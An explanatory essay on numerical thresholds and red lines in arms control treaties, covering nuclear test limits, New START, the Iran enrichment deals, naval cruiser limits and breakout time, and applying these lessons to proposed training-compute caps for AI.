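# Red lines and thresholds in treaties: flexibility, compliance and weaponisation risk

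## What a treaty threshold is

A treaty threshold is a stated value of a measurable quantity at which a treaty duty begins or a prohibition applies. States have agreed on such values for warships, nuclear tests, missiles and chemicals, and researchers have recently proposed them for artificial intelligence. One of the simplest is in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), known as the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974. Under Article I, neither side may carry out an underground weapon test "having a yield exceeding 150 kilotons".

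The quantity here is yield, the energy that the explosion releases, and the value is 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT. The duty binds two states, at any place under their "jurisdiction or control", from 31 March 1976. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, but in 1976 each side announced that it would keep to the limit. The treaty contains no penalty for crossing the line. Each party monitors the other with its own satellites and seismometers, asks questions when something looks wrong, and answers the questions it receives. A party that believes its "supreme interests" are in danger can leave on six months' notice.

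The same article also requires the parties to keep the number of their tests "to a minimum", a duty that has no threshold. A foreign seismologist who estimates that a test reached 200 kilotons can call it a breach, but nobody can identify which test put a country over its minimum.

A number also needs a counting rule. Article II of the *New START Treaty*, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. So the real number of weapons on either side could exceed 1,550 without a breach.

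### Caps, triggers and red lines

A cap, such as the 150-kiloton limit, is a threshold above which the treaty forbids the activity. A trigger is a threshold above which the activity stays legal but the party must declare it, license it or open it to inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention has several triggers. For example, its verification annex obliges states to declare any plant site that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on Schedule 3, a list of substances that industry uses in bulk and that can also serve a weapons programme. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI proposals, calling caps "strict" thresholds and triggers "regulated" thresholds.

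A red line is a limit whose crossing a state declares unacceptable and intends to respond to. It may not include a number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty that contains a red line, a cap and a trigger. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that wants to halt the race to superhuman AI. Its red line is that no party may develop artificial superintelligence, defined as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The response to a state that tries is pressure such as sanctions and, if necessary, disruption of the project. No instrument can measure how close a laboratory is to building such an AI. The draft therefore also caps the amount of computing used to train an AI system and sets a trigger below that cap,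 in the hope that both are far short of what superintelligence would require.

Computing is in this case a proxy, the quantity that a treaty measures in place of the danger it is meant to prevent. Yield was also a proxy. The worry in 1974 was the development of larger warheads. Warhead designs are secret, but other countries can detect the ground shaking from a big explosion. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among exporting states, uses payload and range, as CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* notes. Any proxy can include harmless things and miss dangerous ones. A rocket that launches weather satellites may have the same payload and range as one that carries a warhead, and something dangerous may fall below the threshold because the treaty doesn't measure what makes it dangerous.

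The safety margin is the distance between the highest permitted level and the level at which the danger arises. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to keep Iran's civilian programme at a distance from a first bomb. It allowed Iran to enrich uranium, that is, to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, up to 3.67%. Weapons-grade uranium is at about 90%, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The deal also capped the stockpile at 300 kg, because a large store of lightly enriched uranium would give Iran a head start. Some treaty limits apply to existing arsenals and have no safety margin, because a 150-kiloton device is already a weapon, and so is each of New START's 1,550 warheads.

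Strictness is separate from the margin. It is how much activity the line rules out that a party would otherwise choose. A cap that nobody wants to exceed has no strictness, whatever its value. The 150-kiloton test limit had some, because both countries had conducted many tests above that level in the preceding decade, according to the 1976 White House release *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*.

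### Training compute and FLOP

Most proposed AI thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with hundreds of billions or more in the biggest systems. In training, a computer runs data through the model, compares the output with the output it should have produced, adjusts the parameters slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Each step consists of operations on decimal numbers, such as multiplications. One such operation is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and training compute is measured in FLOPs. Developers have generally needed very large training runs to make frontier models, the most capable models in existence at a given moment, which is why people treat training compute as a proxy for danger.

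FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, and relates to FLOP as kilometres per hour relate to kilometres. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs 989 trillion operations a second at its rated speed, so sixteen of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP (a one followed by 22 zeros) takes about a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take the same chips about two years. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

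Even this quantity needs a counting rule. Computers can store a number with more or fewer digits, and using fewer digits makes each operation less demanding. Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so that a developer cannot lower the count by changing the format.

They would prefer to limit what a system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, so they settle for compute as "an available proxy". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more cautious. It describes the size of a training run as only sometimes a proxy for risk, since much of the danger may come from training a finished model further or running it on a large scale.

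### Seven examples

The lines in the table come from different kinds of agreement. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) distinguishes regimes that keep a technology out of reach, bans on a weapon, limits on its quantity, and rules on its use in war. A threshold can appear in more than one of these. The INF Treaty of 1987 was a ban, but it used two numbers to define what it banned. *The Purposes of Arms Control* points out that the treaty covered only land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

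| Line | Quantity | Value | Cap or trigger | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Yield of an underground nuclear weapon test | 150 kilotons | Cap | In force since 1990 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Enrichment of uranium | 3.67% | Cap | Agreed 2015; United States withdrew 2018 |
| New START | Accountable deployed warheads | 1,550 | Cap | Expired February 2026 |
| INF Treaty | Range of land-based missiles | 500 to 5,500 km | Cap, within the band | Signed 1987; ended 2019 |
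| Chemical Weapons Convention, Schedule 3 | Yearly production of a listed chemical at a plant site | 30 tonnes | Trigger (declaration) | In force since 1997 |
| Scher and colleagues' strict threshold | Training compute | 10^24 FLOP | Cap | Proposal |
| Scher and colleagues' monitored threshold | Training compute | 10^22 FLOP | Trigger (approval and monitoring) | Proposal |

Both AI lines are proposals, and their drafters call the numbers guesses. Other proposals put the cap as high as 10^27 FLOP. No treaty in force appears to contain such a line. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) records that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 founding an intergovernmental body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

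The European Union's AI Act contains a compute threshold, as did a US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the order required reports from developers who used more than a set amount of training compute, and from cloud providers with clusters that ran faster than 10^20 operations per second and whose chips were networked above a set speed. A government can repeal its own order without asking a rival, so the order is a weaker promise to that rival than a treaty would be.

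CEPA, a Washington think tank, regards international AI agreements as premature because nobody yet understands AI well enough to set durable thresholds for it. This objection carries weight against thresholds meant to stand for decades, but less against ones that the parties can revise. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body change the thresholds.

### Joining, complying and checking

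Participation means joining an agreement and staying in it, while compliance means doing what the agreement requires of its members. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without breaching the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they never signed it, while North Korea signed it and later left. A party can also stay within a treaty's numerical limits while breaching its other obligations. In January 2023 the United States found Russia in breach of New START over blocked inspections, and Russia then suspended its participation, but both said they would stay under the numerical limits (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

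Verification is the collection and judgement of evidence on whether parties comply. Many agreements do not provide for it. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), at Uppsala University, reviewed 128 arms control treaties concluded between 1817 and 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate are under no oversight. One reason is that inspection can make a state less secure. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on how the openness that reassures a rival about compliance may also show the rival where to strike.

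Enforcement is a response to a breach that leaves the violator worse off. There is no world police force to do this, so states generally rely on reciprocity, according to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020). If one side cheats, the other stops complying too. Sometimes an institution acts as an intermediary. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but only the UN Security Council can impose sanctions based on the report.

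All of this is harder when the technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) considers almost all technology dual-use to some degree, and distinguishes technologies by how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. If the two uses look alike, verification needs good intelligence or intrusive inspections, and if the technology is widespread, inspections will also reveal much that is unrelated to the treaty. The test limit immediately faced the problem of telling the two uses apart, because its Article III exempted explosions for peaceful purposes, such as large-scale excavation, which also use nuclear explosives. A companion treaty of 1976 therefore barred any individual peaceful explosion above the same 150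 kilotons.

### Three aims that pull against each other

Negotiators choosing a threshold value want to leave room for legitimate activity, such as power reactors, pesticide plants or medical AI. They also want states to be willing to join and comply. Finally, they want a low weaponisation risk, which is the risk that a party turns permitted activity into a weapon, or an equally dangerous capability, before others can act.

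Tightening a threshold, which for most caps means lowering the number, leaves less room for legitimate activity. It usually also makes parties less willing to comply, since each gives up more of what it would otherwise have done and has more to gain from cheating. Weaponisation risk falls as long as the parties stay within the threshold, because anyone starting from the permitted level has further to go to reach a weapon. Loosening the threshold has the opposite effects.

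Willingness is the least predictable of the three. A state gives something up under a limit but gains from the restraint on its rival, so a limit too loose to restrain anyone gives it no reason to join. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) presents an economic model of a pause in AI development between two countries. The agreement can hold if each country's gain from cooperation at least covers the cost of enough monitoring to make cheating unattractive. On that logic, some tightening can make a treaty more attractive, until the sacrifice or the cost of monitoring exceeds the benefit.

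A stricter line reduces weaponisation risk only among the parties that stay in the treaty and comply, and a state that refuses the line is not bound by any limit. A lower line may also be harder to police. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that lowering a compute threshold means more actors are able to break the agreement and inspectors must look for smaller buildings.

Treaties can try to make states more willing to take part without changing the threshold. The IAEA supports civilian nuclear power in its member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, supports peaceful chemistry. Wasil and colleagues interpret both kinds of support as incentives to take part.

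## Why agreements name a line, and what precision costs

Instead of naming a value, negotiators can forbid a purpose, such as making weapons, or promise their best efforts and leave the details for later. Many agreements do this, which makes them easier to sign. The case for naming a value depends on what happens after an agreement is signed.

### The argument for a stated line

The argument has three premises. First, a clear line lets the parties know what to do. A government has to turn a treaty into orders for engineers, generals and plant managers, and "no test above 150 kilotons" is a better order than "as few tests as possible". Second, a rival can recognise a breach by comparing what it observes with the number. Third, a clear line helps other countries agree that a response is due. Sanctions hurt those who impose them and few governments will act alone, so joint action is more likely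 when they agree that someone has crossed the line. A government that expects all this should be less tempted to cheat.

Lawyers have long had a version of this debate, about rules and standards. A speed limit of 90 km/h is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes them by timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a judge gives a standard its content afterwards. Rules therefore take more work to write and less to apply, which makes them worthwhile when the same situation comes up often. They can also prohibit safe conduct and permit dangerous conduct, as when a 90 km/h limit rules out driving at 95 on an empty road but allows 85 in fog.

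A standard such as "reasonable" restraint is weaker in a treaty than in domestic law because there is usually no judge to rule on what counts as reasonable, so each party decides for itself.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained why some lines hold without a judge. For *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is a better choice than 11.40 only because each person expects the other to think of it. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, and he thought that limits in war worked the same way. Two enemies can settle on "no gas" without communicating, but "some gas" would require them to agree on how much and where.

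Zero is a natural focal point for a limit, whereas 150 kilotons becomes one only when the parties agree to write it into a treaty. Nobody can explain why 150 kilotons is tolerable and 160 is not, so once the parties start to excuse small excesses, they have no obvious place to stop.

In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman describes how states work around an adversary's red line when they want to gain something without starting a war. The line may be imprecise, so that nobody knows exactly where it is. It may be incomplete, so that it leaves a way around, or unverifiable, so that a state can cross it and deny having done so.

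All of these have happened. In 1948 the Soviet Union closed the roads and railways into West Berlin without firing on anyone. The Western powers then flew supplies in, which left Moscow to choose between shooting down transport planes and letting them land. In 2014 Russia took Crimea with soldiers who wore no insignia, and at first denied that they were Russian. Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017) counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016, against 13 cases in which a public threat persuaded a state to hand territory over. Taking something quickly and daring the other side to respond is therefore common. The count does not show how many seizures a sharper line would have prevented, because it leaves out lines that nobody tested.

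Syria illustrates both imprecision and the limits of the third premise. In August 2012 President Obama said that his red line was seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moved or used. The following June his administration concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people, and promised the rebels more help in response. In August 2013 a far larger attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. Hardly anyone in Western governments then doubted that Syria had crossed the line. The British parliament still voted 285 to 272 against joining a military response, and Obama eventually accepted a Russian proposal to remove the weapons. A joint response requires countries to agree that a breach has happened, but they must also be willing to accept the burdens of responding.

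### A ban without a number or an inspector

The Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975, is close to a pure standard. Its first article bans germs and toxins "in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, but sets no numerical limit. A vaccine laboratory may keep anthrax, and its own government judges how much it needs. The convention has no inspectorate. A party that suspects a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, itself a party, held a veto.

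The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), trace how much of the programme went into Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded soon after the signing. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, described a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan designed to produce 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in a wartime mobilisation.

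Outsiders had one very good clue, an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. When the United States asked for an explanation, Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and Washington had no right to send anyone to check. Matthew Meselson and colleagues could not interview the families and map the cases until after the Soviet collapse. In 1994 they reported that the cases lay in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

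The convention lacked both a numerical limit and inspections, and these gaps should be considered separately, although this history is often told as a lesson about vague treaties. If the convention had capped anthrax at one kilogram per country but still provided no inspectors, the Soviet programme would have broken the cap many times over, and outsiders would have been no better able to prove it. The programme's managers hid it because they knew it was illegal, so they were not exploiting a grey area.

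Iraq in the 1990s comes close to a case of inspections without a numerical limit. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council banned Iraq from having any biological weapons, set no permitted quantity, and sent inspectors with very broad rights. By 1995 they had found that Iraq had imported around 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria are cultured, although its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Iraq could not explain the difference and soon admitted to an offensive programme. The inspectors had worked out their own benchmark from what a civilian health service needs. They could do so because Iraq had lost a war and could not easily refuse them entry, so the case shows what inspections can achieve but doesn't tell us what states would agree to.

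This evidence suggests that the lack of inspections explains more of the treaty's failure in the Soviet case than the lack of a numerical limit. A limit would have mattered more in doubtful cases. When American and British experts visited Biopreparat sites in 1991, they saw large fermenters and chambers for testing aerosols, and their hosts described the work as defensive. An agreed limit on such equipment would have made that claim harder to make. A limit on the germs would have done little, because bacteria from a permitted vial can multiply into a stockpile above the limit within weeks.

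The Chemical Weapons Convention has both tonnage thresholds and inspectors, so a comparison with it cannot separate their effects. Countries spent six years negotiating a similar protocol for biological weapons, with declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats.

### Iran: zero, and then no number at all

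American policy towards Iran has recently gone from one extreme of precision to the other. In the talks of 2025 and early 2026, the United States demanded that Iran enrich no uranium at all. Jake Sullivan, who helped negotiate the 2015 deal, says in Dawn's *How new deal may differ from Obama-era nuclear accord* (2026) that under this position any enrichment for Iran would have to happen in another country. Iran answered that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it a right to enrich under monitoring.

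Zero enrichment has all of Schelling's advantages as a line. One working centrifuge would be a breach, and nobody would have to argue about percentages. But Iran refused to accept it. Oman, which was mediating, tried applying zero to the stockpile instead. In February 2026 its foreign minister announced that Iran had agreed to hold no stock of enriched uranium, and he argued that a country that cannot accumulate the material cannot build a bomb. According to *Пробив в преговорите САЩ-Иран* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, the United States was still insisting on a full ban on enrichment. By the IAEA's estimate, Iran then held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

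The Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding of June 2026 ended the war for a time. *US releases official agreement with Iran*, by Treene, Liptak and Salem, reproduces the American text, which closely matches the Iranian version summarised in China Daily's *Iran's official news agency releases full text of US-Iran MoU* (2026). The memorandum's 14 paragraphs set a 60-day deadline for a final deal, a 30-day deadline for lifting the American naval blockade and a minimum of $300 billion for reconstruction, but they contain no figures on uranium. Iran reaffirms that it will not acquire nuclear weapons and promises to keep its nuclear programme at the "status quo", which the text does not define. Both sides agree to "discuss the issue of enrichment".

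Iran and the United States described their agreement differently even before they signed it. An American official quoted in Japan Today's *Iran deal very close; signing possible in coming days, U.S. official says* expected that Iran would dismantle its programme and that its enriched uranium would leave the country, but the published text requires neither. Within a week of the signing, the two governments also disagreed over the return of inspectors (The Week, *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). Their dispute over shipping centred on a promise of "best efforts" (Geo News, *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?*, 2026).

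| Issue | Text of the memorandum | American reading | Iranian position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | The parties will agree on a mechanism; at a minimum, dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision | Iran will destroy the stockpile | The material stays in Iran |
| Enrichment | The parties will discuss it | A long or permanent halt | A right to enrich |
| Inspectors | The IAEA supervises the dilution | Inspectors return, with stronger powers | Only under existing safeguards and Iranian law |
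| Strait of Hormuz | Iran uses its best efforts for safe passage, free of charge for 60 days | Iran must let ships through | Iran manages the strait |

The day after the text came out, James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, predicted trouble. In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (2026), he accuses the negotiators of hiding their disagreements behind imprecise language and gives two precedents. In 2003 Iran promised three European governments that it would suspend all enrichment activities. Iran took this to allow making centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, but the Europeans took it to forbid both. The deal collapsed in less than a year. A second deal in 2004 defined the suspension better but committed Iran to negotiate "objective guarantees" of peaceful use. Iran disagreed with the Europeans that this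 meant giving up enrichment for good, and the deal collapsed the following year.

Acton sees the same problem with a promise to keep the "status quo". Much of Iran's enriched uranium lies under bombed sites. If Iran dug it out and called the work an environmental clean-up, it would be unclear whether it had broken its promise. He contrasts this with the 2015 nuclear deal, which allowed some enrichment and spelled out the limits, checks and rewards in 159 pages. The American director of national intelligence judged in 2018 that Iran was complying with that deal. Acton advises accepting a looser line if that is necessary to get a clear one.

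The deal's defenders answer that the vagueness was useful. An American official told reporters not to read too much into the language, because the private understandings mattered more. That is a poor defence because, as Acton points out, a state that will not keep a written promise is unlikely to keep an unwritten one. Dawn's *After the US-Iran MoU*, published in Pakistan, the country that mediated, makes a better argument, that the memorandum was meant only to stop the fighting for long enough to start talking. Its wording on Hormuz cited both international law, which Washington took to mean free navigation, and the sovereign rights of coastal states, which Tehran took to mean control. If the wording had been clearer, one side would not have signed, and the alternative in June was more war.

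Fighting resumed 15 days after the deal, according to Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi. Iran fired on ships that used a route it had not approved, the United States revoked its licence for Iranian oil sales on 7 July, and President Trump declared the ceasefire over. *Islamabad MoU* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, acknowledges that the 60 days ended without a final agreement.

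This partly proves Acton right. A vague clause did lead to the break, but it concerned shipping. The nuclear clauses were hardly tested, because the memorandum postponed talks on them until the parties had begun to carry out the rest. Some of the clearer promises failed too. The memorandum plainly required the United States to allow Iranian oil exports, but Washington withdrew the permission in anger over Hormuz. The 2015 deal has a similar weakness as evidence, since the United States left even though the deal's precision let everyone see that Iran was complying.

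The American red line on enrichment has meanwhile become unclear. Weiss (2026), in *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran*, traces it from a "red line" against any enrichment in April 2026, to a possible 20-year suspension in May, to a reported willingness in November to allow enrichment to 3.67%, the same figure as in 2015. The November report relies on unnamed sources of the broadcaster Al Arabiya. According to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*, the same broadcaster reported less than two weeks later that Washington wanted written guarantees against any future enrichment. Iran has drawn red lines too, and in JNS's *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile*, Araghchi rules out sending the 60% material abroad. Yeni Şafak's *Araghchi* reports him saying at the end of November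 that there was nothing new in the talks. The two sides have not agreed on any limit on enrichment.

### What moves when one thing is counted

Precise lines have drawbacks, as vague ones obviously do. The main objection to precision is that activity shifts to whatever the line leaves out, as two well-documented cases show.

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an interim agreement in 1972 that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600, with separate ceilings of 710 and 950 for launchers on submarines. Counting launchers was attractive because satellites can photograph silos and submarines. Satellite photographs cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, and the agreement did not limit warheads.

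By then engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, so the United States and the Soviet Union could add warheads without adding launchers. The United States installed the three-warhead Minuteman III in 550 silos, raising their total from 550 warheads to 1,650. It also put Poseidon missiles, with about ten warheads each, in 496 tubes on 31 submarines, for a total of almost 5,000 warheads. The Soviet Union later put the SS-18, which could carry up to ten warheads, in 308 silos.

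The first Minuteman IIIs were in their silos in 1970, two years before the agreement, so the freeze did not cause the growth. It closed off one way of expanding and left a cheaper one open. Later negotiators tried to close off the second way too. SALT II, signed in 1979, treated every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as carrying them, and the START treaties counted warheads. Each improvement required more information from the other side, and eventually Russian and American inspectors were checking the warheads on one another's missiles.

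The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a different side effect. It was meant mainly to stop a battleship race, and it allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000. To prevent anyone from building battleships under another name, it also limited other warships, apart from aircraft carriers, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but it did not limit how many of these smaller ships a navy could have.

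The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Most cruisers of the time displaced between 4,000 and 7,000 tons and carried guns of about 6 inches. The limit was set higher largely because Britain wanted to keep some new ships of nearly 10,000 tons with 7.5-inch guns. But no admiral wanted a cruiser weaker than the treaty allowed a rival to build. All five signatories were soon building what sailors called "treaty cruisers", using the maximum size meant to restrain them as the target for new designs.

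A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on cruiser numbers. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited the United States to 18 cruisers with 8-inch guns, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12, and put ships with guns of up to 6.1 inches in a separate class. Japan and the United States then designed big cruisers with fifteen guns of roughly 6 inches. After the treaties lapsed, Japan replaced the guns on its ships with 8-inch ones.

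The 1922 treaty was still not a failure, because the signatories scrapped or cancelled dozens of battleships, and a 10,000-ton cruiser is a much smaller weapon than a 35,000-ton battleship. Any line that people work around can be judged by how dangerous the substitute is compared with what the line stopped. The cruisers look tolerable by that measure, but the extra warheads do not. Each warhead on a Minuteman III yielded about 170 kilotons, compared with roughly 1,200 for the single warhead on the older Minuteman II. But 170 kilotons is still about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and one launcher could now destroy three separate targets.

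A drafter can respond by counting more things, but each new quantity needs its own counting rule, its own checks and more bargaining. Adding a general standard, such as a ban on evading the treaty's purpose, is easier but brings back the argument about what the words mean. Many treaties combine the two, with numbers for the cases the negotiators foresaw and a general duty that covers the others, though less firmly.

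### Is it an established finding?

Successful agreements that specify thresholds are easy to find, and people who favour thresholds sometimes claim this as a historical pattern. Examples alone can't establish that pattern, and the available datasets were not built to test it.

Two analyses from the Alva Myrdal Centre come closest among recent work. Both are short pieces from a two-day research event in April 2026, so they are better read as first looks at the centre's database than as finished studies. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, is the review of 128 agreements mentioned earlier. It sorts them into four levels of oversight: independent verification, self-reporting, consultation only, and none. Nearly 40% of the agreements are in the last level, although one of the piece's headings puts the figure in terms of weapons. The review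 counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Some of the sorting is debatable. For example, the piece lists SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, but SALT relied on each side's own satellites.

*Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the intensity of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of mechanisms, how deep inspectors can go and whether inspections happen automatically, using weights the team chose. START I scores highest at 58.69, while the 2015 Iran deal scores 48.82 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82. Agreements on more dangerous weapons score about 14 points higher on average. The team attributes the exceptions to politics, arguing that the United States and the Soviet Union each had the means and the motive to demand strict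 checks from the other, which large groups of states rarely have.

Both analyses measure oversight. Neither records whether an agreement states a threshold or whether it worked, and stating a threshold has no simple relationship to success. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 scores 17.35, lower than the Biological Weapons Convention. It bans military activity on the continent outright, without specifying quantities, and has kept Antarctica free of military bases and weapons for more than sixty years. A simple explanation is that nobody badly wanted a base there. The ban had little strictness, in the sense used earlier, and a vague or unchecked line can last a long time if it forbids what no one plans to do.

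The most careful sample of treaties is older and covers much more than weapons. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), Barbara Koremenos drew 234 agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, 47 of them about security. She coded how each was designed, including how precise it was, how long it lasted and whether it provided for monitoring or punishment. Random selection is an advantage because writers on arms control otherwise return to the same dozen famous treaties. But she studied why agreements are designed as they are, and did not score them for success.

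Her main result, that a treaty's design follows the problem it addresses, makes it hard to compare precise treaties with vague ones. Only about half of agreements have a procedure for settling disputes, for example, and they tend to be the ones whose parties face uncertainty or a temptation to cheat. If negotiators also write precise limits mainly where they distrust each other, then precise treaties deal with harder problems and may break down more often even though the precision helps. The bias could also run the other way. States that already agree on substance find it easy to write down a number, so a precise text may reflect goodwill that would have made almost any text work.

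Failed negotiations are even harder to include, because the Treaty Series holds only agreements that states concluded and registered. It has no entry for the Geneva conference of 1927 or for the talks in which the United States asked Iran for zero enrichment. In both, the number itself was a large part of the disagreement.

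## Lines set too loosely: breakout time and the time left to respond

A line can fail even when it is precise, every party accepts it and inspectors watch it closely. If the highest permitted level is close to the dangerous one, a party can cross the line and reach the dangerous level before anyone can stop it. The threat of a response then does little to deter a violation, because a government that expects to get there before others can act has little to fear from being caught.

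### The breakout condition

Nuclear specialists call such a dash a breakout. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* describes it as reaching a nuclear weapons capability as a fait accompli, before diplomatic pressure or military action can prevent it. A line leaves enough time for a response only if:

breakout time > detection time + response time

Breakout time is how long a party needs to get from the permitted level to the dangerous one. Detection time runs from the first forbidden step until other governments are sure enough to act. Response time is how long they then need to make the violator stop. The response window is breakout time minus detection time.

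If breakout takes twelve months and inspectors need one month to discover it, governments have eleven months to negotiate, impose sanctions and, if those fail, threaten force. If breakout takes three months, they have two months. If it takes a week, the inspectors discover it about three weeks after the material is ready.

Sanctions can take years to hurt, while an air strike takes hours once the aircraft are in place, so a short breakout time favours force. In *Can a Credible Nuclear Breakout Time With Iran Be Restored?*, Levite (2021), a former deputy head of Israel's atomic energy commission, argues that a breakout time of a year would have given diplomats an adequate chance with Iran and that three months makes success much less likely. He adds that the states Iran threatens would assume the worst about any secret weapons work. That gives them a further reason not to wait.

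Negotiators can lengthen breakout time with a lower cap, a smaller stockpile or less equipment, which mostly burdens the party under the limit. They can shorten detection time with more inspectors, more cameras and faster access to suspicious sites, but this costs money and exposes secrets. They can shorten response time by agreeing on penalties in advance, although governments still have to be willing to impose them.

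### One year to one weapon's worth

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), is the best-known attempt to build an agreement around this condition. Before the talks made progress, Iran had enriched some uranium to 20%. It was running more than 10,000 centrifuges and had enough low-enriched uranium for about half a dozen weapons if enriched further, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program*. American officials put the breakout time at two to three months.

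The negotiators aimed to raise Iran's breakout time to at least a year. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* explains that they wanted to make breakout harder and less attractive for more than a decade, but did not expect to make it impossible, since Iran already had the scientists and the industry.

The limits are in the EEAS's *Annex I*, the technical part of the deal as the European Union's diplomatic service publishes it.

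| What the deal limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Stockpile of enriched uranium | 300 kg, counted as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060, all of the oldest type, the IR-1 | 10 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow, an underground site | None | 15 years |

Other clauses dealt with plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. They required Iran to redesign a reactor that would have produced it and banned Iran from separating plutonium from used fuel for 15 years.

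Breakout time is roughly the enrichment work still to do, divided by the rate at which the centrifuges can do it. The first two limits increase the work and the third reduces the rate. Together they give a breakout time of about a year, as a rough calculation shows. A former IAEA safeguards official, writing for the Washington Institute, gives the total work needed for one weapon, and *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025) gives the output that the IR-1 has achieved in practice. On those figures, 5,060 machines starting from natural uranium would need about fifteen months. Starting with the permitted 300 kg would save about a fifth of the work, which brings the time down to twelve months. The calculation leaves out machines that Iran could add, which would shorten the time, and delays it would meet, which would lengthen it.

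The deal also shortened detection time. Inspectors could visit the enrichment plant at Natanz daily, and instruments there measured the enrichment level continuously. If the IAEA suspected a site that Iran had not declared, Iran had 14 days to satisfy the agency. A commission of the eight participants then had 7 days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had 3 more days to comply. The whole process could take up to 24 days. The commission needed only five votes to decide, so the United States, the European Union and the three European states could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

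Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean up a site. The objection is stronger for computer work or tests with conventional explosives than for work with uranium, which leaves traces that are hard to remove. IAEA inspectors have since found uranium particles at sites Iran had not declared.

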